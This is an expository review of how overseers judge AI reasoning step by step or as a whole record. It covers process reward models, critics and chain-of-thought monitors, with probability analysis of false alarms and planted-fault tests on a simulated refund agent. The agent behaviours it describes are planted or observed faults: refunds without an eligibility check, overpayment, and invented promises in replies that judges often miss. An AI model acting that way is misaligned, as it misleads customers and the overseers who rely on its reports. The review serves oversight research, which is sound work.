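# Step-level and whole-trajectory judgments in the oversight of AI reasoning

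## What counts as a step, a trajectory and a judgment

Language models usually write out their reasoning on a hard problem before they answer. This chain of thought gives an overseer more to check than the answer alone. The overseer may be a person but is often another model, because models produce far more of this text than people can read. An overseer can judge the steps one at a time, or read the whole record and give a single verdict. Researchers have tried both methods on mathematics, computer code and the logs of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using tools. Both methods have difficulty with a long record that contains a single flawed step, when that step looks sound.

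For example, a pupil asked to simplify 16/64 writes "cancel the sixes", then "so the answer is 1/4". The answer is right, but the cancelling is invalid, because the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 when the true value is 1/3.

An outcome judgment is a verdict on the final answer or result alone, and this record passes. A step-level judgment gives each step its own verdict, and any judge that understands fractions will reject the cancelling step. A whole-trajectory judgment is one verdict on the complete record, from the task to the final answer or last action, by a judge that reads all of it. That judge should also reject this record, since it will have read the bad step.

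Outcome judgments and whole-trajectory judgments are easy to confuse because each yields one verdict per record. The verdicts differ when flawed reasoning reaches a correct answer, which happens more often as problems get harder. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), mathematicians looked for the first wrong step in solutions written by language models. Among solutions with the correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems and 51.8% on the hardest olympiad-level set.

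Test scores can hide the difference between judging an answer and judging the reasoning behind it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 model-written solutions to very hard physics questions. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer through at least one false step. A check of the answer alone passes the 130 and catches the 83, but misses all 24. Its accuracy, averaged equally across the faulty and sound groups, is still 0.888, while the best of eight language models that read the full solutions without knowing the answer scored 0.844. Giving those models the correct answer pushed them towards outcome judging. They caught 30 percentage points more of the wrong-answer solutions but did not improve on the other 24.

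### Cutting a record into steps

A step is one unit of a reasoning record, such as a line of a solution, a deduction in a proof or an agent's action. People choose where one step ends and the next begins, and *TRACES* (2026), which reviews the usual ways of doing this, finds no agreed definition of a step.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, avoided the problem by training their model to put each step on its own line. Many later papers instead split the text wherever the model leaves a blank line. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this works badly. A model writes "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", and then the equation after a blank line. The rule counts these as two steps, although the first contains nothing to judge. For models that reason at length before answering, the rule produces more than 150 pieces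 of about 30 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). Xiong and colleagues trained small models to mark their own step boundaries, so that each step was a complete move in the argument. The smallest model's average solution went from 9.6 steps to 6.0, with no loss of accuracy.

Some models do the opposite and put several deductions in one long paragraph. Zheng and colleagues found both patterns in their data, so they removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, distrust this method for long records because the model may split the text differently on each run and may alter the wording. They split at a blank line only where the text before it ends a sentence, which keeps most code and multi-line algebra in one piece. But a fixed rule can work better for some models than for others. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy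 as a Reliability Signal* (2026), one blank-line rule left between 0.0% and 14.0% of records unusable, depending on which of four models had written them.

Cutting by sentence gives more uniform units, but also more units to judge. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) compares the two cuts on 100 records and finds that sentence cuts raised the share of units holding a single kind of thought from 73.2% to 89.0%, and the number of units per record from about 112 to 182. Many sentences contain no claim ("Let us consider this approach"), so the method in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) first picks out the ones that can be checked. *ATTNPO* (2026) instead looks for words that signal a turn in the reasoning, such as "Wait" or "Therefore".

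A proof can be divided into individual deductions. The method in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites a proof as a set of modules, checks each one, and maps the results back onto the original steps. For agents, the natural step is an action, often together with the reasoning the model wrote just before it.

How reasoning is divided into steps changes the judge's task. If the steps are too small, the judge sees fragments, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes trained scorers marking down valid reasoning only because a step boundary fell in an awkward place. If the steps are too large, judging each one amounts to judging a short trajectory as a whole. Smaller steps also require more verdicts, so a judge that must clear 150 steps has 150 chances to raise a false alarm.

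Even when people agree on where steps begin and end, they disagree about which steps are wrong. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) count an unsupported claim in a competition proof as wrong, along with anything derived from an earlier mistake. Yeadon and colleagues accept a plausible but unproved claim, but count a false side remark as an error even if it affects nothing. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) use a separate category, "accumulation error", for a step that is valid in itself but rests on a bad premise. Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by asking only for the earliest wrong step, or for a statement that there is none. This task is called first-error location.

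Calling a step "good" is ambiguous. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) separate validity (the step contains no error) from utility (the step helps to reach the right answer). Cancelling the sixes is invalid, but it has high utility for this one fraction. Some step scorers are trained on utility labels, so they can give a high score to an invalid step.

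### What the judge sees, what it is asked, and how verdicts combine

The distinction between "step-level" and "whole-trajectory" oversight covers three independent choices in building an overseer.

Judgments differ in how much the judge sees. A judge that sees only the step can catch an arithmetic slip but cannot tell whether "hence x = 3" follows from what came before. A judge can also see the step with everything before it, as in the work of Xiong and colleagues, or the entire record, including later steps. Mukherjee and colleagues had the judge check a step's logic against only the earlier steps it depends on. This judge was 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate at identifying errors than one that read all the preceding steps. Their method also split one broad question into several specific ones, so the narrower view may not account for the whole improvement.

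Judgments also differ in the question the judge is asked. Lee and Hockenmaier list three that researchers commonly use: whether this step is correct, where the first error is, and whether the whole record is correct. A judge that sees the entire record can still be asked about step 7, so how much the judge sees does not determine the question.

Verdicts on individual steps can be combined into one verdict on the trajectory in different ways. The strictest is the any-flag rule, which rejects a trajectory if any step is flagged. It follows from the definition in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), where a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is. Lightman and colleagues multiply the steps' probabilities of being correct, so one doubtful step lowers the trajectory's score, as do many slightly doubtful ones.

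The checker in *PRISM* (2026) shows that a judge can assess individual steps while seeing the whole solution. It receives the problem, all the steps and the proposed answer, and returns a verdict on every step. The solution passes only if all the steps and the answer pass. The term "step-level" accurately describes what this checker judges, but misleadingly suggests that it sees only one step at a time.

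Published labels can mislead in the same way. Pandit and colleagues report "response-level" scores, but they compute these by applying the any-flag rule to verdicts on individual steps. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) uses the same benchmark but asks for one verdict on the whole proof. The two papers' whole-proof scores therefore measure different things.

Comparisons that change several choices at once are hard to interpret. Yeadon and colleagues had their eight models judge the physics solutions in one reading, then step by step with the later steps hidden and the any-flag rule applied. Average accuracy on faulty and sound solutions was 0.637 for the single reading and 0.614 for the stepwise version. The stepwise judges saw less, answered a different question and had more chances to raise a false alarm. Yeadon and colleagues point out that the result doesn't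 show which of these differences lowered accuracy.

### Four kinds of judge

Developers train an outcome reward model (ORM) to score a solution by whether its final answer is right. The model resembles a whole-trajectory judge because it reads the whole solution, but its training labels usually come from checking the answer, so the 16/64 record would go into the training set as a success.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. After each step, the PRM of Lightman and colleagues gives the probability that the step is correct, without explanation. People labeled the steps it was trained on, but later developers have often generated their labels automatically.

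A generative critic is a language model that writes out its check before giving a verdict. Most are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt, though Xiong and colleagues trained one specifically as a critic. A critic can address any of the three questions, and its written check lets a reader see why it objected.

A monitor is a model or program that reads another model's reasoning or actions and raises alarms. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) stress the difference between monitors that read both reasoning and actions and those that read only actions, because comparing the two shows how much the reasoning helps an overseer. A monitor cannot find a bad step in the chain of thought if the model never wrote it down. The reasoning may also be becoming less useful to overseers. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6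 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

### Counting successes and failures

Suppose a judge examines 200 records. Half are sound, and half contain exactly one wrong step. The judge either passes each record or flags it and names a step. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged, correct step named | Flagged, other step named | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
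| Faulty records | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound records | – | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of faulty items that the judge flags, here 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags, here 10%. Neither figure means much without the other. In tests by Yeadon and colleagues, for example, one model caught 97% of the faulty solutions but also flagged 92% of the sound ones.

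Balanced F1 combines the two. It is the harmonic mean of the catch rate, C, and the share of sound items accepted, S:

balanced F1 = 2 × C × S / (C + S)

For the invented judge this gives 2 × 0.80 × 0.90 / 1.70, or about 0.85. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a judge that flags everything or nothing scores zero. The model with the 97% catch rate scores about 0.14. Zheng and colleagues call this measure "F1", but the ordinary F1 score uses precision, the share of alarms that are justified, which depends on how common faults are. If only one record in a hundred were faulty, the invented judge would raise about twelve false alarms for every fault it caught, but its balanced F1 would not change.

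Papers differ on which case they call "positive". Pandit and colleagues use it for a sound step, so their "true negative rate" is the catch rate and their "true positive rate" is the share of sound items accepted. *Pessimistic Verification* follows the same convention. *Pseudo-Formalization*, on the same proofs, calls a proof positive when it contains a wrong step. A "true positive rate of 90%" can therefore mean that a judge catches 90% of errors or that it accepts 90% of sound work.

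### Flagging the record and finding the step

In the invented example, the judge flagged 80 faulty records but named the wrong step in 30 of them. Those 30 are successes if a flag only stops the record or sends it to a person, but failures if someone will repair the named step or train a model on the verdict. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) therefore treats such failures as a separate category of mistake. When scored on first-error location, the judge is right on 50% of faulty records and 90% of sound ones, and its balanced F1 drops from 0.85 to 0.64.

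Real judges show such a gap. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) put one planted error (a fault inserted by experimenters, who therefore know where it is) into each of 450 sound solutions. Three language models flagged 88% to 94% of the altered solutions and named the exact step in 56% to 68%. They also flagged 40% to 55% of the same solutions before the errors were added, so they probably flagged some of the altered solutions because they tend to object, not because they found the error.

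Part of the gap comes from the records themselves. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first visible inconsistency may appear well after the mistake that caused it. People also have trouble locating errors. Six annotators marked 18 physics solutions in a pilot for Yeadon and colleagues, and pairs of them agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error and 43% of the time on the exact step. A low location score may therefore reflect uncertain labels as well as a weak judge.

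Naming a step also doesn't prove that the judge found an error there. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models sound solutions along with a false answer described as known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the new flags the models blamed a step inside the reasoning, where the reference labels recorded no error. The models had apparently inferred from the answer that something must be wrong, then picked a step to blame.

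## What probability and learning theory predict

Elementary probability shows how a step-level judge's catches and false alarms add up over a trajectory under the any-flag rule.

### One wrong step among twenty

Suppose a judge checks each step of an n-step trajectory. It flags a sound step with probability a (its per-step false-alarm rate) and a wrong step with probability h (its per-step catch rate). Suppose also that its verdicts are independent, so a flag on step 3 does not change the chance of a flag on step 4.

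The judge accepts a sound trajectory only if it passes all n steps. It passes each one with probability 1 − a, so:

chance of flagging a sound trajectory = 1 − (1 − a)^n

If exactly one step is wrong, the judge accepts the trajectory only by missing that step and passing the other n − 1:

chance of flagging a trajectory with one wrong step = 1 − (1 − h) × (1 − a)^(n − 1)

Suppose a judge checks a 20-step trajectory one step at a time, with a 2% chance of flagging a sound step and a 70% chance of flagging a wrong one. If these judgments are independent, it will reject about 33% of sound trajectories and 80% of those with one wrong step. The 80% overstates its skill, because in about 10% of the flawed trajectories it misses the wrong step and rejects the trajectory only because it flagged a sound one.

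The judge does even worse at locating the first error, because it has to flag the wrong step and pass every step before it. If the wrong step is number k, the chance of doing both is h × (1 − a)^(k − 1), which falls from 70% for the first step to 48% for the twentieth and averages 58% over all positions.

When errors are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 trajectories contain a wrong step. The judge flags about 80 of those 100 and about 3,290 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only 2.4% of its alarms are correct.

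To raise false alarms on only 5% of sound 20-step trajectories, the judge needs a per-step false-alarm rate of about 0.26%, roughly an eighth of the original 2%. At 150 steps, a length that splitting at blank lines can produce, it needs a rate of 0.034%. In the 20-step example, only about one alarm in eight would be real even if the stricter judge still caught 70% of wrong steps. Its catch rate would probably drop too, because a judge that flags fewer steps will miss more of the subtle errors.

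Subtracting the first formula from the second gives the difference between the two flagging rates:

(h − a) × (1 − a)^(n − 1)

The difference between the rates at which the judge flags faulty and sound trajectories shrinks geometrically as trajectories get longer. It is 46 percentage points at 20 steps but only 3 at 150, where a flag gives the overseer almost no evidence of a fault because the judge flags 98% of faulty trajectories and 95% of sound ones.

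A whole-trajectory judge gives one verdict, so its false alarms do not build up in this way. If it caught 56% of faulty trajectories and flagged 10% of sound ones, the difference between those rates would be 46 points, the same as for the stepwise judge at 20 steps. About 5% of its alarms would be real, twice the stepwise judge's share, but it would miss 44 of every hundred faulty trajectories instead of 20. Which judge is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. The whole-trajectory judge's catch rate can't be derived from probability theory, and it may fall as trajectories get longer.

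### When verdicts are not independent

A judge's mistakes within a single trajectory are seldom independent. If it misunderstands the notation, for instance, it may flag half the steps, so false alarms cluster in a few trajectories. Suppose sound trajectories have 20 steps each and the judge wrongly flags 2% of all their steps. In the extreme case, it flags every step in 2% of the trajectories and none in the others, so its trajectory-level false-alarm rate is 2%. If no trajectory has more than one false alarm, the rate is 20 × 2%, or 40%.

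The per-step rates alone are therefore consistent with any trajectory-level rate from 2% to 40% for sound trajectories, and from 70% to 100% for those with one wrong step. The 33% from the independence formula is near the top of the range for sound trajectories. An overseer has to measure the trajectory-level rate directly. Later experiments with human-labeled errors show that false alarms rise as judges make more calls.

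Correlation between the judge's readings of the same step makes rereading less effective. Suppose the judge reads each step three times and goes with the majority. If the readings are independent, the per-step false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.12% and the catch rate rises from 70% to 78%. The any-flag rule then rejects only 2.3% of sound trajectories and still rejects 79% of faulty ones, which would largely solve the problem with three times as many readings. But a model that accepts a wrong step on the first reading is likely to accept it on the third. If the judge always misses the same 30% of errors, which are likely to be the subtle ones, rereading catches none of them.

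An error can also change the verdicts on later steps. The formula treats every step after the error as sound, but a judge that follows the rule of Pandit and colleagues will flag any later step that depends on the error. This gives the judge more chances to stop the trajectory, though it may then misidentify where the error occurred. A judge that has accepted a false premise may instead pass every step that follows from it. The formulas also assume that there is one wrong step, but some faulty arguments contain no wrong step.

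### Combining scores

To judge a whole solution with a PRM, an overseer has to combine the scores of its steps into one number. *VersaPRM* (2025) lists the minimum, the average and the last score as methods. Lightman and colleagues used the product. Another option is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores.

The table applies these rules to three invented solutions. In the first, 19 steps, including the last, score 0.95 and one scores 0.10. In the other two, every step is sound and scores 0.95.

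| Rule | 20 steps, one at 0.10 | 20 sound steps | 100 sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Averaging step scores obscures a single bad step. A sound solution whose steps all score 0.90 would rank below a faulty one with a higher mean, and in a 200-step solution a single score of 0.10 would lower the mean by less than 0.005.

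A bad step lowers the minimum step score however long the solution is. But the minimum falls below a threshold exactly when at least one step's score does, so rejecting solutions with a low minimum is equivalent to the any-flag rule, which rejects a solution if any step is flagged, and false alarms build up in the same way.

The product also drops sharply with the bad step, but it penalizes longer solutions. A sound solution of 64 steps, each scored 0.95, gets a lower product than the faulty 20-step one. This penalty is appropriate if each score is the true probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. The product is then the probability that the whole solution is correct, even if the steps are not independent. A solution with a real 5% risk of error at each of 100 steps almost certainly contains an error. The penalty is unfair if the scorer never goes above 0.95,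 even for steps that are certainly right.

The geometric mean removes the penalty for length but again reduces the effect of a bad step. It was the best or nearly the best rule for choosing among eight solutions in *Grounding the Score* (2026). The paper also describes a rule that divides the position of the first negatively scored step by the number of steps, or gives 1 if there is no such step. A first error at step 5 of 20 gives 0.25, but one at step 20 gives 1, the same as no error.

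These rules suit scores that measure whether a step is correct, but many PRMs learn from estimates of the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. To get these estimates, developers have a model finish the partial solution several times and record how often it reaches the right answer. Each completion is called a rollout.

Suppose a hard problem is solved correctly in five steps, with rollout scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The early scores are low because the problem is hard, even though every step is correct. The minimum is 0.2 and the product is about 0.03, but the last score is 1.0. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues for using the last score for this reason, and adds that rollout estimates should not be multiplied because they depend on one another. In its tests, the last score did much better than the minimum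 or product for scorers trained on rollouts, but worse for scorers trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge.

Earlier work found much the same. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), which used rollout labels, also got the best results from the last score, and it suggests that previous papers had preferred the minimum because they trained on right-or-wrong labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that the last score works poorly with step scorers trained on human labels and much better with those trained on rollout labels. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024), which also used rollout labels, got better results from rules that emphasize high scores, even the maximum, than from the minimum or product.

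*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) found that, for scores of step validity, the minimum beat both kinds of mean by a large margin. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean did slightly better than the minimum and that the maximum did poorly, but it still used the minimum on the grounds that a single error invalidates a proof.

Most of these comparisons measured how well a rule picks one solution out of several, not how well it catches a wrong step. A rule can pick well by favoring solutions that end in the right answer, even when they contain errors. The last score and the maximum both give 0.95 to the faulty solution in the table, so neither would alert an overseer to it.

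### Learning from totals

Developers also use step scores as rewards in training. Step rewards seem to have an advantage over a single total, because a learner that sees only the total must work out which of its actions earned it. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that under certain conditions this takes less data than one might expect.

The setting is reinforcement learning from a fixed set of N trajectories, already produced by an older policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It takes H actions per trajectory, and each action earns a reward that depends on the current state. Under process supervision the learner sees the reward for every step, and under outcome supervision it sees only their sum, which lies between 0 and 1. In both cases it must find a policy with a high average total reward.

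With only the totals, the learner starts from a set R of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. It picks the candidate whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error in predicting a new policy's average total is at most a constant times:

H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(|R| / δ) / N)

Here |R| is the number of candidates, and C measures how well the old data cover the new policy's behavior. C is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of the new policy's chance of reaching the pair to the old policy's chance. If the new policy can reach a pair that the old policy never reaches, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

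The result is strong because it compares policies on single states and actions instead of whole trajectories. Suppose the old policy made 20 yes-or-no choices by tossing a coin, and the new one always chooses yes. The new policy produces the sequence of 20 yeses about a million times as often as the old one did. But if each state records only how many choices have been made, the new policy chooses yes in each state only twice as often. The theorem requires enough data to cover this factor of two, not the factor of a million.

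The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. A learned reward function might be far too high early in a trajectory and far too low later, yet predict the total correctly. But many beginnings lead to the same state, and many endings follow from it. If the errors in the beginnings varied widely, no ending's error could cancel them all, and some totals would be wrong. Accurate totals therefore require the error to be nearly constant across the beginnings that reach a commonly visited state, and across the endings that follow it.

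Under this bound, keeping the error fixed requires the number of records, N, to grow with the cube of the trajectory length, H, so a trajectory ten times as long may need a thousand times as many records. This polynomial growth is far slower than the exponential growth that comparing whole trajectories can give. Once the learner has estimated the step rewards, it can fill them in on fresh records and use any algorithm designed for process supervision. Jia and colleagues conclude that, given this coverage, outcome supervision is no harder statistically than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the length.

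The coverage condition is a serious limitation for written reasoning. When a language model chooses its next token, its state is normally all the text so far. After 20 choices the state contains all 20, so the ratio at the last choice is again a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Their improvement applies where different histories can lead to the same state, as in robotics.

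The theorem also covers only data collected in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that gathers its own data as it goes. With a comparable coverage condition, totals are again almost as good as step rewards. Without one, totals can be far worse. Chen and colleagues construct two-step problems, with rewards that depend on d features, where the number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards but exponentially in d with totals.

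### Progress as a step reward

Jia and colleagues also examine rewards that developers compute from rollouts. For any policy μ, the value of a state is the total reward μ would earn on average from there. The Q-value of an action is the same average if μ takes that action first. The advantage is the Q-value minus the value, so it measures how much the action improves μ's average total reward.

The advantage function of a fixed policy μ can provably serve as a process reward. For any policy, the average sum of these advantages along a trajectory equals that policy's average true reward minus μ's average true reward. Because μ's average true reward is the same for every policy being compared, the policy that earns the most advantage also earns the highest average true reward.

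Q-values do not have this property, as a two-step example shows. The first move leads to room B or room C and earns nothing. In B, the best action earns 1 and the worst earns 0. In C, the best action earns 2/3 and the worst earns 1/2. The best plan is to go to B and take the best action there. Let μ be a policy that goes to B and always takes the worst action in either room. Under μ, the Q-value of moving to B is 0, and that of moving to C is 1/2.

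With Q-values as rewards, the best plan through B earns 0 + 1 = 1 and the best plan through C earns 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6. A learner that maximizes this reward goes to C and gets a true reward of only 2/3. The Q-value of the first move already includes reward expected from the second, so adding the two Q-values counts some reward twice. With advantages as rewards, the plan through C earns 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and the learner correctly chooses B.

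### Why a good training signal may miss a false step

These theorems concern learning a good policy, which is a different problem from finding a wrong step. A learned reward function can rank policies correctly but score individual steps incorrectly. If two steps always occur together, and the true rewards are 0 for the first and 1 for the second, a function that swaps the rewards still predicts every total correctly. It works just as well for training, but an overseer who used it to find the weaker step would pick the wrong one.

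The theorems also assume the rewards are correct. In Jia and colleagues' setting, the learner receives the exact total reward, whereas an overseer has to decide whether a judge's verdict is right. Their result therefore can't show whether that judge should read one step at a time or the whole record.

An advantage also measures a step's usefulness, not its validity, so a false step need not lower the chance of success. If the pupil simplifying 16/64 had a 60% chance of reaching the right answer before cancelling the sixes, and is nearly certain to reach it afterwards, the invalid step has an advantage of about 0.4. A false side remark that affects nothing has an advantage of zero, as does a slip that the solver will certainly notice and correct. A valid step can have a negative advantage if it leads to a dead end.

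### Learning to find the first wrong step

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies how a verifier can detect errors in reasoning. The verifier sees the problem and the first step, then the problem and the first two steps, and so on, answering yes or no each time to whether the newest step follows. Under the any-flag rule, a single no rejects the trajectory, and the first no marks the error. The verifier succeeds on a faulty trajectory only if its first no falls on the first wrong step.

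To train it, the learner receives trajectories with the first wrong step marked, or a label saying that there is none. It then picks, from a set of candidate verifiers, one that makes no mistakes on these examples. If the set contains a perfect verifier, the number of examples needed for an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is:

(1/ε) × (ln(number of candidates) + ln(1/δ))

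With a million candidates, about 370 labeled trajectories are enough for an error rate of at most 5% with 99% confidence. A candidate that is wrong on more than 5% of trajectories has less than a 95% chance of matching each label, so it is very unlikely that any such candidate will match all 370.

The length of the trajectories does not appear in this formula. For infinite candidate sets of limited complexity, Balcan and colleagues prove a bound that grows only with the logarithm of the maximum length, which doubles between 20 steps and 400. This is consistent with the any-flag formulas, where length matters much more, because ε here is the error rate for whole trajectories. A verifier that meets the target must therefore have the very low per-step error rate that long trajectories require. The theorem assumes that such a verifier is among the candidates, and real judges may be far less accurate.

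The result also doesn't show that detection requires step labels. The same counting argument works if each training label marks only whether the whole trajectory is sound. The chosen verifier would then accept and reject trajectories just as reliably, but it might flag the wrong step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) claims that step labels reduce the number of examples a verifier needs, but the formulas in its proof give a smaller number for outcome labels, so the claim is not established.

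Balcan and colleagues stress that their guarantee holds only for trajectories like those in training. If a model is given the step the verifier rejected, it can rewrite that step and try again, and the rewritten trajectories may be unlike anything in the training data. Even without such a shift, repeated attempts make it more likely that an error gets through. If a judge catches a wrong step 70% of the time and its verdicts are independent, it has about a 66% chance of missing the error in at least one of three flawed versions.

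They therefore also study verifiers that, on most problems, reject every faulty trajectory, however the model produced it. This requires a finite set of possible steps and a trusted source of correct solutions. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees them all, the number of training problems needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate verifiers. If each problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees one at random, the number needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidates. The verifier may also reject valid reasoning that the trusted source would not have produced.

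## Experiments that plant one error in a sound record

The formulas for the any-flag rule require a judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate as inputs. One way to measure these rates is to plant a single error in a sound record and see whether the judge flags it.

### Why the judge must also see the original

A judge that flags the altered record may not have noticed the planted error, since it might have flagged the original too, as the models in Mittal and Arike's test often did. Experimenters can address this by showing the judge each version separately and counting a catch only if it flags the altered version and passes the original.

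Comparing a judge's verdict on an altered record with its verdict on the original is a stronger control than measuring a false-alarm rate on unrelated sound records. Judges object to some kinds of sound record far more than to others, perhaps because of odd notation or a terse style. The original and its altered copy share those features, so any difference between their verdicts must come from the planted error or from randomness in the judge.

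Counting catches in this way still gives some credit for lucky guesses. A judge that tosses a coin will flag only the altered version in a quarter of pairs. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoids this problem by using paired discrimination, which is the share of altered records that the judge flags minus the share of their originals that it flags. A coin-tossing judge scores about zero, as does one that flags everything or nothing. Only a judge that flags every altered record and no originals scores 1.

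The idea comes from software engineering. Mohammadi notes that testers have planted bugs in programs for half a century to measure how well their tests find them.

### Faults in a simulated support desk

Mohammadi tested judges on records from a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. A fixed six-step script acts as the agent. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, pays the refund or escalates the case, and replies. The refund tool pays out even if the script skips the eligibility check, so a run can break the procedure and still end correctly.

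A program plants a fault by changing one step of the script and running the altered script in a fresh copy of the simulation, so the tools' responses are genuine. For example, a request for the policy on a product that doesn't exist fails just as it would in an unscripted run.

A fault is loud if the run ends with the wrong refund, or without the refund or escalation that the case needed. It is silent if the run ends as it should. The wording of the reply does not affect this classification, so a false promise to the customer counts as silent. The set has 100 clean runs, 175 runs with a silent fault and 125 with a loud one.

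| Planted fault (50 runs each) | Silent or loud | Reply changes? | Share the outcome judge flags | Share the 14B step judge flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Silent | No | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | Silent | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | Half of each | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds more than the authorized amount | Loud | No | 76% | 100% |
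| Stops before refunding or escalating | Loud | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Silent | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (100 clean runs) | – | – | 33% | 0% |

The outcome judge was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that saw only the request and the final reply. It flagged 45% of silent faults and 84% of loud ones, but also 33% of clean runs. Four of the six faults leave the reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them. It still flagged many runs with these faults because it also flagged the same replies in the clean runs.

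How often the judge objected depended on the kind of request. It flagged 13 of 17 sound full-price refunds, but none of the 50 sound runs where the order was too old, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else, so faults that can occur only when a refund is due looked easier to catch. The judge's paired discrimination was only 0.16 overall, and all of it came from the two faults that change the reply. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the catch rates on the other four faults fell from between 34% and 76% to between 20% and 26%.

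The step judge used the same 14B model, but it received the whole record and instructions to check each step in order. It flagged 77% of silent faults, 98% of loud ones and none of the 100 clean runs, for a paired discrimination of 0.83. It caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. Whenever it flagged a fault in a step the agent had carried out, it also identified the right step.

Almost all the judge's misses were invented promises, of which it caught 9 out of 50. Of the four versions of the promise, it caught the one about a voucher all eight times and the other three only once in 42 attempts. In one run, the reply claims that the agent has cancelled a subscription, though no tool response mentions one. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that they followed the procedure and passed the run with 92% confidence. It evidently checked every action without checking the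 final claim against the evidence.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, did far worse with the same instructions. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, so its 99% catch rate does not show that it could tell faulty runs from clean ones. Its paired discrimination was slightly below zero. It did name the planted step in 222 of its 297 flags on faulty runs, so it often located the error in runs that had one. Mohammadi tried only one prompt, which may partly explain the poor result.

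Taking a majority vote over three readings by the 14B model took three times as long as a single reading and caught no more faults. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those 42 cases none of the three readings raised a flag. The readings are correlated, so rereading is less effective than the independence formula predicts.

### Seeing the steps and checking the steps

The outcome judge and the step judge differed in both input and task. Mohammadi separated these two differences in a second experiment, whose predictions were public before the runs began. The 14B model received either the reply alone or the full record, and had to either judge the reply or check each step. The table gives the model's paired discrimination over all 300 faults.

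| | Judge the reply | Check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the request and reply | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Sees every step as well | 0.66 | 0.84 |

Seeing the steps made the larger difference. With the full record, the model raised no false alarms on 141 clean runs under either instruction. It also caught every refund that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount, even when asked to judge the reply.

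The instruction affected how often the model caught two less conspicuous faults. It flagged 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups when told to judge the reply, and all 100 when told to check each step. Neither instruction made it catch invented promises reliably.

These results are only indirect evidence about step-level and whole-trajectory judgment. No judge gave a separate verdict on each step, because the "step judge" reads the complete record at once and returns a single verdict along with the first wrong step. No judge was asked simply whether the whole run was sound, either, because the judge instructed to assess the reply could object only if the reply gave a reason to. The experiment does show that a judge given the whole record can miss an error if its instructions direct its attention elsewhere.

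### From scripted runs to real ones

The step judge raised no false alarms in 100 runs, but these runs followed nearly the same script with different customers and orders. Even for runs this similar, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that if the true rate were 3.6% and 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's alarms would be real.

To test less artificial faults, Mohammadi had the 14B model itself act as the agent in 60 cases. Automatic checks of the procedure and the outcome found 13 faulty runs, and the agent had stopped too early in all of them. The judge that saw and checked every step caught 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests.

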